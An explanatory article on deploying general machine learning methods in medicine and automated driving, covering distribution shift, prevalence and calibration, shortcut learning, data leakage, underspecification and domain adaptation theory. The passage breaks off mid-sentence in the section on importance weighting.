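# Using general machine learning methods in safety-critical settings: domain adaptation, validation and the reporting of limitations

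## General methods, safety-critical use and the gap between training and use

General machine learning methods are learning algorithms and pre-trained models that were not built for one particular task. The same type of image classifier can sort holiday photographs, chest X-rays or frames from a car's front camera. Researchers usually compare such methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of examples with known answers. Hospitals and vehicle makers then use the methods in safety-critical settings, where a wrong or missing output can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. A benchmark score is weak evidence that a system will work well in these settings, because the benchmark data were collected under one set of conditions (the source domain) and the system will run under another (the target domain). This difference causes many of the failures seen in practice.

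### From examples to decisions

Most of these systems use supervised learning. A developer gathers examples that each pair an input x (a scan, a row of blood results, a camera frame) with a label y (pneumonia or not, pedestrian or not). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs closely match the labels. The trained model estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input.

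A model with enough parameters can memorize the labels of its training examples, so good results on those examples prove little. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual remedy of splitting the data into three sets. The developer fits the model to the training set, and uses the validation set to monitor learning and stop before the model fits its training examples too closely. The test set is not used until training is over, and the model's score on it estimates how well the model will do on new examples.

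That estimate holds for new examples drawn in the same way as the old ones. Random splitting makes the test set resemble the training set, but both may still differ from the patients in a clinic. Castro and colleagues give the example of a collection of skin images with biopsy results. Doctors send a patient for biopsy only when the lesion looks suspicious, so every image in the collection shows a suspicious lesion. A model's score on the held-out part of this collection, however high, is therefore no guide to its performance on the ordinary moles that make up most of what a family doctor sees. Developers also often reuse the same test set as they revise a model, so information about the test set leaks into the design and the reported score becomes unrealistic. This is hard to detect in live use because new patients arrive without a confirmed diagnosis.

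Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a model's predicted probability into a decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest form of the resulting rule, which is to treat the patient only if f(x) > λ, where f(x) is the model's prediction and λ is the threshold. A car that brakes when its confidence in an obstacle passes some value follows the same rule. In an alarm system, lowering λ catches more true cases but sets off more false alarms. The right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is, and the training data usually doesn't include that information.

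### What makes a use safety-critical

ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, grades a hazard by severity (how bad the injury could be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter) and controllability (whether a person could still avert the harm). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this scheme to the neural networks that interpret camera images in automated cars. A network that misses an object in unfamiliar conditions can cause a fatal collision. A late response receives the worst controllability grade because no driver could override it in time, while detecting an obstacle that isn't there receives a milder grade because the driver may be able to regain control. Automated cars at Level 4 and above don't rely on a driver to take over.

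The same questions apply in a hospital ward. A doctor can tolerate an unnecessary blood test, but an infection that staff miss for six hours may become untreatable.

Dangerous situations are also rare, which makes them hard to test. If one camera frame in 10,000 shows a particular hazard, a test set of 10,000 frames will contain about one example, and a system that misses the hazard every time will still be right on 99.99% of frames. Test sets built for difficult conditions can also contain few examples of some objects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026), the night-time portion of the driving data has 487 images containing 2,000 cars and 22 trucks, so any percentage for trucks at night is based on only 22 examples.

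### The measures, and why prevalence matters

Overall accuracy hides failures of this kind, so medicine relies on measures that keep the two sorts of error apart. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Neither number answers the question a nurse has when the alarm sounds, which is whether this patient is ill. The answer to that is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is:

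PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and let it screen 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | about 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 999 of 9,990 | about 1% |

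The system is the same in every row. On a ward where one patient in ten has the condition, half the alarms are false. On a ward where one in a hundred has it, eleven in twelve are false, and staff who notice this may well stop responding to alarms.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system in the table has an AUROC of 0.9 in every row because AUROC does not depend on prevalence. This makes it convenient for comparing algorithms, but a hospital cannot use a published AUROC to predict how many false alarms it will have.

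Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. The table shows how easily calibration can be lost between settings. If developers in the first setting attach a risk of 50% to every alarm, they are correct there, but the same figure overstates the risk sixfold in the second setting. The ranking of patients is unaffected, so checking AUROC alone would not reveal the error.

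### Distribution shift

The general account of such failures starts from the joint distribution p(x,y), the probability of meeting a given input together with a given label. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, writes P for this distribution at the source and Q for the distribution at the target. Distribution shift simply means that P and Q differ. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution,

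p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y),

and the standard types of shift correspond to changes in one factor or another.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, include new scanners, new imaging protocols and changed patient demographics among its causes. A hospital that develops a tumour-outlining model on a 3-tesla research scanner and then runs it on ordinary 1.5-tesla machines has this problem. The model can fail even though the relation it learned still holds, because it learned that relation only where it had examples and has to extrapolate elsewhere.

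Object detectors for cars also perform worse in bad weather and darkness. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them, without any adaptation, in fog, rain, snow and at night. Mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, fell by up to 62.90% relative to clear weather, with the worst result at night. The clear images came from BDD100K and the adverse ones from ACDC, so the drop also reflects other differences between the two datasets, and the study goes too far in attributing it to the environment alone.

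**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same in those who have it. Label shift also changes p(y|x). In the prevalence table, the probability of illness given the same alarm fell from 50% to 8%. This change follows from the new prevalence by Bayes' rule, so label shift is comparatively easy to correct if nothing else has changed.

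The mix of road users can differ between cities, which gives a driving example of label shift. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) compares six datasets, including one recorded in Beijing with about 31,000 labelled people, mainly cyclists. A classifier that has learned those proportions will favour "cyclist" in doubtful cases, which is the wrong tendency in a city where nearly everyone walks. This is not pure label shift, because cyclists in two cities are unlikely to look the same, and the Beijing proportions partly reflect a decision to collect images of cyclists.

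**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), so the same input calls for a different answer. In its purest form, p(x) does not change. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening*, a review of AI for gynaecological cancers, gives an example from chest radiology in which certain patchy patterns that readers would have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards be labelled as COVID-19. For a model that detects bacterial pneumonia, the correct answer for those images would then change from "yes" to "no".

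Differences in traffic law between countries can create a gap between training and use. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) assembled *GeoDrive-Bench*, a set of 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from six countries, choosing situations that look alike but require different actions. For example, turning right on a red light is generally prohibited in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore, but often permitted in China and the United States. On the same type of task, the accuracy of the openly available vision-language models they tested varied by tens of percentage points between countries. Most errors came from missing knowledge of local rules rather than from misreading the image.

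This benchmark also shows that the type of shift depends on what the input includes. Its scenes contain number plates and road signs from which a model could work out the country. The move from Ohio to Osaka is covariate shift if x includes those clues, because the correct answer given x stays the same, and concept shift if they are cropped out. Recording more context, such as the country, the date or the treatments already given, can therefore turn a shift that no model could handle into one that a model could in principle learn.

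Real moves seldom involve only one type of shift. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving policy trained on human driving in Boston, unchanged, in a simulation of Singapore, where the road layout differs and traffic keeps to the left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of scenarios, against more than 90% after adaptation to the Singapore map. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes all three types of shift that its developers expect when a bedside warning system moves from a Boston hospital to a second site. Patients there may have higher baseline levels of a cardiac blood marker. The rate of deterioration, about 4.4% per five-minute window in Boston, is unknown at the new site. If doctors there intervene earlier, patients with identical readings would be less likely to deteriorate.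 The developers had not yet measured any of these expected differences.

Telling the types of shift apart matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for changed prevalence may drastically worsen calibration when the shift is actually caused by a change in the images.

### Changed definitions, and changes that the system causes

Two further forms of shift are easy to miss, because patients and roads can stay exactly as they were.

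People may define the outcome differently in training and in use. Castro and colleagues use the term annotation shift for cases in which the same image would receive different labels in different places, for instance because two health centres follow different grading scales or because trainees label the images in one and senior radiologists in the other. They see no clear solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again. Driving datasets have similar discrepancies. *ParisLuco3D* (2023), which presents a dataset for testing laser-scanner perception, points out that bike lanes belong to the road in one widely used dataset and to the sidewalk in another. A model trained on the first and tested on the second will be penalised for reading the scene correctly, and a planner using its output may treat a bike lane as space to drive in. *ParisLuco3D* calls this mismatch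 of definitions "label shift", a term that most of the literature reserves for a change in p(y).

The other form arises when a system changes what people do and so changes the outcomes it was built to predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall never happens. The prediction looks like a false alarm in the records, so the model appears less accurate when staff respond well.

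In the second case, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. When developers retrain the model on new records that include several such deaths, the prediction for similar patients falls to 0%.

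Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the usual monitoring can miss harm of this second sort. In their example, a medical centre decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that when everyone is treated, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. A model that ranks patients by tumour growth then has an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new policy, the slow group still has 60 survivors, but the fast group has only 20. A monitoring dashboard would show an improvement because the AUROC rises to 0.71, even though 20 more patients have died.

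The proof covers a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no feature. In this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome, so it is useless for decisions. A fall in accuracy after deployment may therefore be a sign of success, and interpreting it requires knowing which treatment each patient received.

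### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Inputs are easy to monitor because every scan and camera frame already passes through the system, whereas labels require expert time or a wait for the outcome. It is therefore useful to know how much can be learned from inputs alone.

Unlabelled inputs can reveal covariate shift, which is by definition a change in the input distribution p(x). They can often reveal label shift too, because p(x) is a mixture of the inputs typical of each label, and changing the proportions of the labels usually changes the mixture. They cannot reveal a pure concept shift, because the relationship between inputs and labels changes while p(x) stays the same.

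Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on ten datasets in *When to Trust a PFN*. Their monitor compares batches of unlabelled inputs with reference data and raises an alarm when they seem to differ. To create concept shift, they permuted the labels without changing the inputs, which cut the underlying model's accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, the monitor's AUROC for detecting the affected batches stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The apparent exception arose because a side effect of sampling had slightly disturbed the inputs. The monitor detected label shift on seven datasets with an AUROC of 0.92 or more. It failed on two others, where the inputs typical of each label overlap so heavily that changing the label proportions hardly alters the overall mix of inputs.

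Detecting that inputs have changed is also easier than finding out why. Roschewitz and colleagues could distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift in medical images without labels, with an average success rate of 95% for prevalence shift given 1,000 test images. But their procedure chooses only between prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of both, so it cannot identify concept shift. More generally, Tasche states that unlabelled target data do not permit meaningful prediction of the target labels without any assumptions about the nature of the shift.

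Concept shift and changed definitions therefore require fresh labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes how health care often relies on stand-ins such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days when the outcome of interest takes 90. Stand-ins are quicker to obtain, but they also change the definition of the outcome. Where the system influences treatment, even perfect labels can't show whether the prediction was right, because they record what happened after people acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole hospital units to work with or without the model.

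### Stating where a system is meant to work

No test covers every possible target domain, so developers limit their claims to a stated one. Medical device developers customarily state an **intended use**, which covers the device's purpose, users, population and setting. For example, software may be intended to help radiologists prioritise chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments. Developers of automated vehicles likewise state an **operational design domain** (ODD), which covers the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the vehicle is designed to work. An operator might restrict its cars to mapped streets in one city, below a certain speed and never in snow.

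Both forms mainly describe the inputs a system should receive, so they protect best against covariate shift. An ODD restricted to daylight excludes the night scenes on which the detectors of Mahin and colleagues failed, and a geographical boundary also fixes which traffic laws apply. Both forms protect less well against label shift and concept shift. The description "adults on general wards" fits both a ward where one patient in ten has the condition and one where one in a hundred does, and it still fits after doctors change how they treat these patients.

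## Shortcuts, data leakage and underspecification

A stated intended use or operational design domain protects people only if the system works inside it, and three faults can make a high test score poor evidence that it does. A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the source data but not dependably elsewhere. Data leakage is an error in the study that gives the model information during training or testing that it would not have in use. Underspecification means that the same training procedure could have produced many models with equal test scores, some of which would behave differently under new conditions.

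Researchers can detect a shortcut by altering or removing the suspected feature. They find leakage by reading the code and repeating the analysis without the error. To detect underspecification, they train the same model several times and compare the resulting models on unfamiliar data.

### How an X-ray classifier learns the hospital

Training favours any feature that lowers the model's error, whether or not a doctor would consider it relevant. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than at another, a model trained on X-rays from both can lower its error by recognising where each one was taken.

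*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana hospital network. Zech and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test images.

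| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts separately. The pooled figure can be higher because AUROC compares every case with every non-case, including those from the other hospital. In the pooled set, over nine in ten cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten non-cases came from the NIH, so nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were between a Mount Sinai case and an NIH non-case. A model gets all of these right if it scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

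A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the resulting differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

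To test whether unequal prevalence caused the problem, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset has only 39 pneumonia images. Mount Sinai also labelled pneumonia more liberally, so some of the difference in prevalence comes from how pneumonia was defined.

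Early work on COVID-19 created the same problem in an extreme form. Several groups took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another, so any visible difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) reproduced this design by combining 408 positive images, mostly cut from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. AUROC fell from 0.992 on internal test data to 0.76 on external data for one set of models, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage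 over chance.

Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a change in the definition of a positive case is an unlikely explanation. They also computed saliency maps, which show the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. The maps often highlighted left-right markers and image edges as well as the lungs.

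DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.99% to about 99%, so the marker was not the model's only evidence. They also swapped random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect.

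These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave judged in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Testing at another hospital revealed much of the problem in both studies, but it can't detect a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Zech and colleagues describe a possible example involving collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well on archived images from any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

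Editing the image can reveal this kind of shortcut, but only if someone already suspects the feature. Saliency maps give a rough idea of which features to suspect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. Each "detective" is a network that recognises one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If it can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can only find shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

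### Removing the image from medical questions

Large multimodal models, which accept text and images together, face a similar problem on medical benchmarks. The wording of a multiple-choice question meant to test image reading may give away the answer. Researchers can check for this by removing the image and asking the question again.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of questions from medical journals, with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. These results alone don't prove that the model used a shortcut, because a doctor may also be able to answer from the description of the patient's symptoms. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image and whose text contained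 no clue to the answer. Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Much of GPT-5's text-only score came from hints in the wrong options, as the bottom row shows. Plausible wrong options can hint at the right one, and when irrelevant options replaced them, the text-only score fell to chance. With the image, the irrelevant options made the task easier, so GPT-5 was clearly using the picture as well. The evidence on reordering is weaker, because the text-only loss amounts to ten questions, while the score with images rose by eight.

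Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they attribute to memorised links between images and answers. But a model that kept its old answers would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used many of the new images. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

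*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This measure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On the 175 questions above, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy without images, but only 38% of its advantage over chance.

An experiment by Asadi and colleagues gives stronger evidence that a benchmark can fail to measure image reading. They trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, the model outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that chose a system by its ReXVQA score could therefore buy one that cannot read X-rays.

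Later benchmarks still have this problem. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 72.0% to 54.9%. Across the five models tested this way, scores for medical knowledge fell by 19–26%, while scores for perception and for the reasoning behind the answer fell by 32–76%. Reporting these scores separately shows visual ability better than overall accuracy does. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) used questions from Polish specialist examinations. Only GPT-5.6 beat the approximate human reference, and the models generally gained more from the question text than from the image. The models also beat chance when given only the answer options.

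Images also go missing in practice, for example when an upload fails. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that had not been supplied. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from the missing images included heart attacks and melanoma. A model should say that there is no image, but this response is marked wrong when accuracy is scored. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the text-only version of the 175 questions because it usually declined to answer.

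A simple change in the prompt can make a model less likely to give a diagnosis when the image lacks the evidence for one. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases. When prompted to describe the lesion before deciding, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases, up from 12%.

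The result of an image-removal test also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied an image was present. A benchmark designer who screens out guessable questions with the prompt that asks for a guess will therefore miss some of them. The test can't establish how a model reaches its answer when it has the image.

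### Data leakage

*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. This definition is broad enough to include the mismatched COVID-19 collections. More commonly, the term refers only to information that crosses from the test set into training, or from the future into the prediction.

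One form of data leakage is overlap between training and test sets. If a patient has an X-ray in each set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Zech and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. Merging public datasets can reintroduce overlap when two of them contain the same images. A review of 62 COVID-19 imaging studies, cited in *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, warned of such "Frankenstein" datasets.

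Leakage also occurs when a predictor, such as an antibiotic order used to predict sepsis, was recorded after the outcome or because of it. The model then appears to predict something that the staff already knew or suspected.

Preprocessing the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets is a less obvious source of leakage. Researchers who study a rare outcome often add copies of the rare cases, or artificial variants of them, to balance the data. If they do this before the split, near-identical cases end up in both sets. *REFORMS* cites a reanalysis that found this error in 11 of 24 papers on predicting premature birth. Filling in missing values before the split can also leak information.

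Research on predicting civil wars shows how much data leakage can matter. Kapoor and Narayanan found 15 recent papers that tested their predictions on held-out data, 12 of which shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage. These were exactly the four papers that claimed machine learning methods, such as random forests, predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

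In one of the four papers, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing. Its authors filled the gaps using the training and test data together, including the test outcomes, so the filled-in values reflected the outcomes that the model was supposed to predict. Two other papers reused data that the same authors had filled in, although one of these papers had set out to correct errors in the original study. The fourth paper's predictors included other datasets' records of civil wars.

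With the errors corrected, machine learning did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, its lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.015. In the paper with the duplicate civil-war variables, no corrected model beat simply predicting the same outcome as the year before. Flexible methods may have gained more from the leaks because they can exploit patterns that logistic regression misses, but four papers are too few to establish this.

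Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by reading the code, because none was visible in the text of the papers. This check is impossible when authors don't share their code. Papers also often leave out details needed to check for errors. *From Promise to Practice* (Azar, Tronchin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 papers on image segmentation, the task of outlining objects such as tumours, and found that many did not make clear how they handled common pitfalls.

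Testing a model on new data from another hospital can expose faulty preprocessing and patients who appear in both the training and test sets, as long as the researchers don't repeat the error. It may not expose predictors recorded after the outcome, because the other hospital's archive will contain the same kind of late entries. Running the system on live data exposes them, since the entries don't yet exist when the model makes its prediction.

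### Underspecification

A simple example shows how two models can have equal scores and different faults. Suppose that in the training hospital a shadow on the lung (x₁) and a marker in the corner (x₂) both equal 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. Consider the family of models

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂.

Every value of w gives perfect predictions on data from the training hospital, so a test set from there cannot distinguish w = 1, which uses only the shadow, from w = 0, which uses only the marker. In a hospital that doesn't use the marker, the model with w = 1 still works, but the model with w = 0 misses every case. The training data don't determine w, so it may depend on the random starting point of training.

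D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong results on held-out data from the training domain. They contrast this situation, in which the models differ from one another, with cases in which the data lead every good model to the same shortcut. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. Their judgement may have relied on information that was not in the photograph, so the best-scoring model had to use the ink, and every well-trained copy would share this fault.

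D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

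They repeated the experiment with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies agreed closely on images from familiar camera types, but their AUROCs varied more on a camera type absent from training. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic using that camera could receive well-calibrated or misleading risk estimates, depending on which copy the developer shipped.

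Across ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four types examined. For the other, type IV on a six-point scale of skin colour, the p-value was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four comparisons. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Retraining with new seeds is a limited test because it produces only some of the models that the procedure could return. Agreement between copies therefore doesn't rule out underspecification. The test also has to include unfamiliar data on which the copies behave differently. The eye-disease networks would have looked interchangeable without images from the new camera. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and a hospital that buys a finished system usually cannot retrain it.

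A buyer can put several finished products through the same difficult tests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared seven language models on 240 clinical cases. All performed well on the clean versions, but their results diverged sharply when the researchers changed how the cases were told. This shows that good scores on ordinary tests can hide large differences between models, as they do in underspecification, though the study doesn't test underspecification directly because the models differed in much more than their random seeds. Measuring stability alone can also mislead. Some compressed models seldom changed their answers under stress, but only because they had stopped working properly.

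### Whether more data removes these faults

Many developers expect larger and more varied training data to solve these problems, and some evidence supports this. The pneumonia model trained on two hospitals scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital model, although the size of the gain is uncertain because there were few cases there. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. It averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues conclude that newer multimodal models have made modest but real gains under stress testing. Pavlitska and colleagues, writing about automated driving, accept that better data or training can often fix faults caused by biased or insufficient data, but they consider faults inherent in the design of neural networks harder to remove.

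But copies of the larger classifier still differed in accuracy on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, against 0.1 on ordinary images. All 30 copies started from the same pre-trained model, so the experiment did not measure any variation that pre-training might add. The multimodal models that failed image-removal tests also had far more training data than any X-ray classifier of 2018, though most of those models date from 2025.

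Adding more data does not remove a shortcut if the new data contain the same association. In the experiment with 20,000 patients, the number of images and the overall rate of pneumonia stayed constant, and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals created the fault. With another million images from the mismatched COVID-19 collections, an image's source would still have predicted its label just as well. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images to match the patients on whom the system will be used.

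More data can also make leakage worse. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, which contains many benchmark questions and answers. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmark's contents. They call for private benchmarks, whose questions stay out of public training data.

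## Domain adaptation: what the theory allows and what the methods do

The most direct remedy for these faults is to train on data that matches the patients or roads the system will be used on, but this requires labelled examples from the target domain, which are often scarce. Domain adaptation means changing a model, its output or its decision threshold to make the model work in the target domain with few or no such examples. In the most studied version, unsupervised adaptation, the developer has labelled examples from the source domain but only unlabelled inputs from the target domain. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about what the two domains have in common.

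### An upper limit on the target error

The usual guarantees in learning theory do not apply here, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, because they assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a replacement for classifiers with two possible outputs. For every classifier h in a family H,

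ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the target error and the source error, the shares of cases that h gets wrong in each domain.
- d_HΔH is the divergence between the two input distributions, as far as models in H can detect it. Take any two models in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is half the divergence.
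- λ is the joint error. It belongs to the single model in H that does best on both domains together, and it equals that model's source error plus its target error. (It has nothing to do with the decision threshold λ used earlier.)

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest combined source and target error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the joint error, which is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and the joint error is 4%, the target error is at most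 19%.

A developer can measure the source error on a labelled test set. Estimating the divergence needs no labels, and Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. With finite samples, the full theorem adds a margin for estimation error. But the joint error includes error on the target, so nobody can estimate it without target labels. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers often assume it is tiny.

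The bound can also be too loose to use. Zech and colleagues trained a network that distinguished NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai X-rays almost without error. For a family of models that includes such a network, half the divergence is close to 1, so the bound would allow a target error of 100%. Yet the NIH-trained model ranked patients only somewhat less well at Mount Sinai than on NIH data. The bound is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting a system's error at a new site.

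### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a remedy for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but p(y|x) does not. The developer multiplies each source example's contribution to training by p_T(x)/p_S(x), which compares how common such inputs are in the target and in the source. The weighted average error on source examples then estimates the error in the target, because

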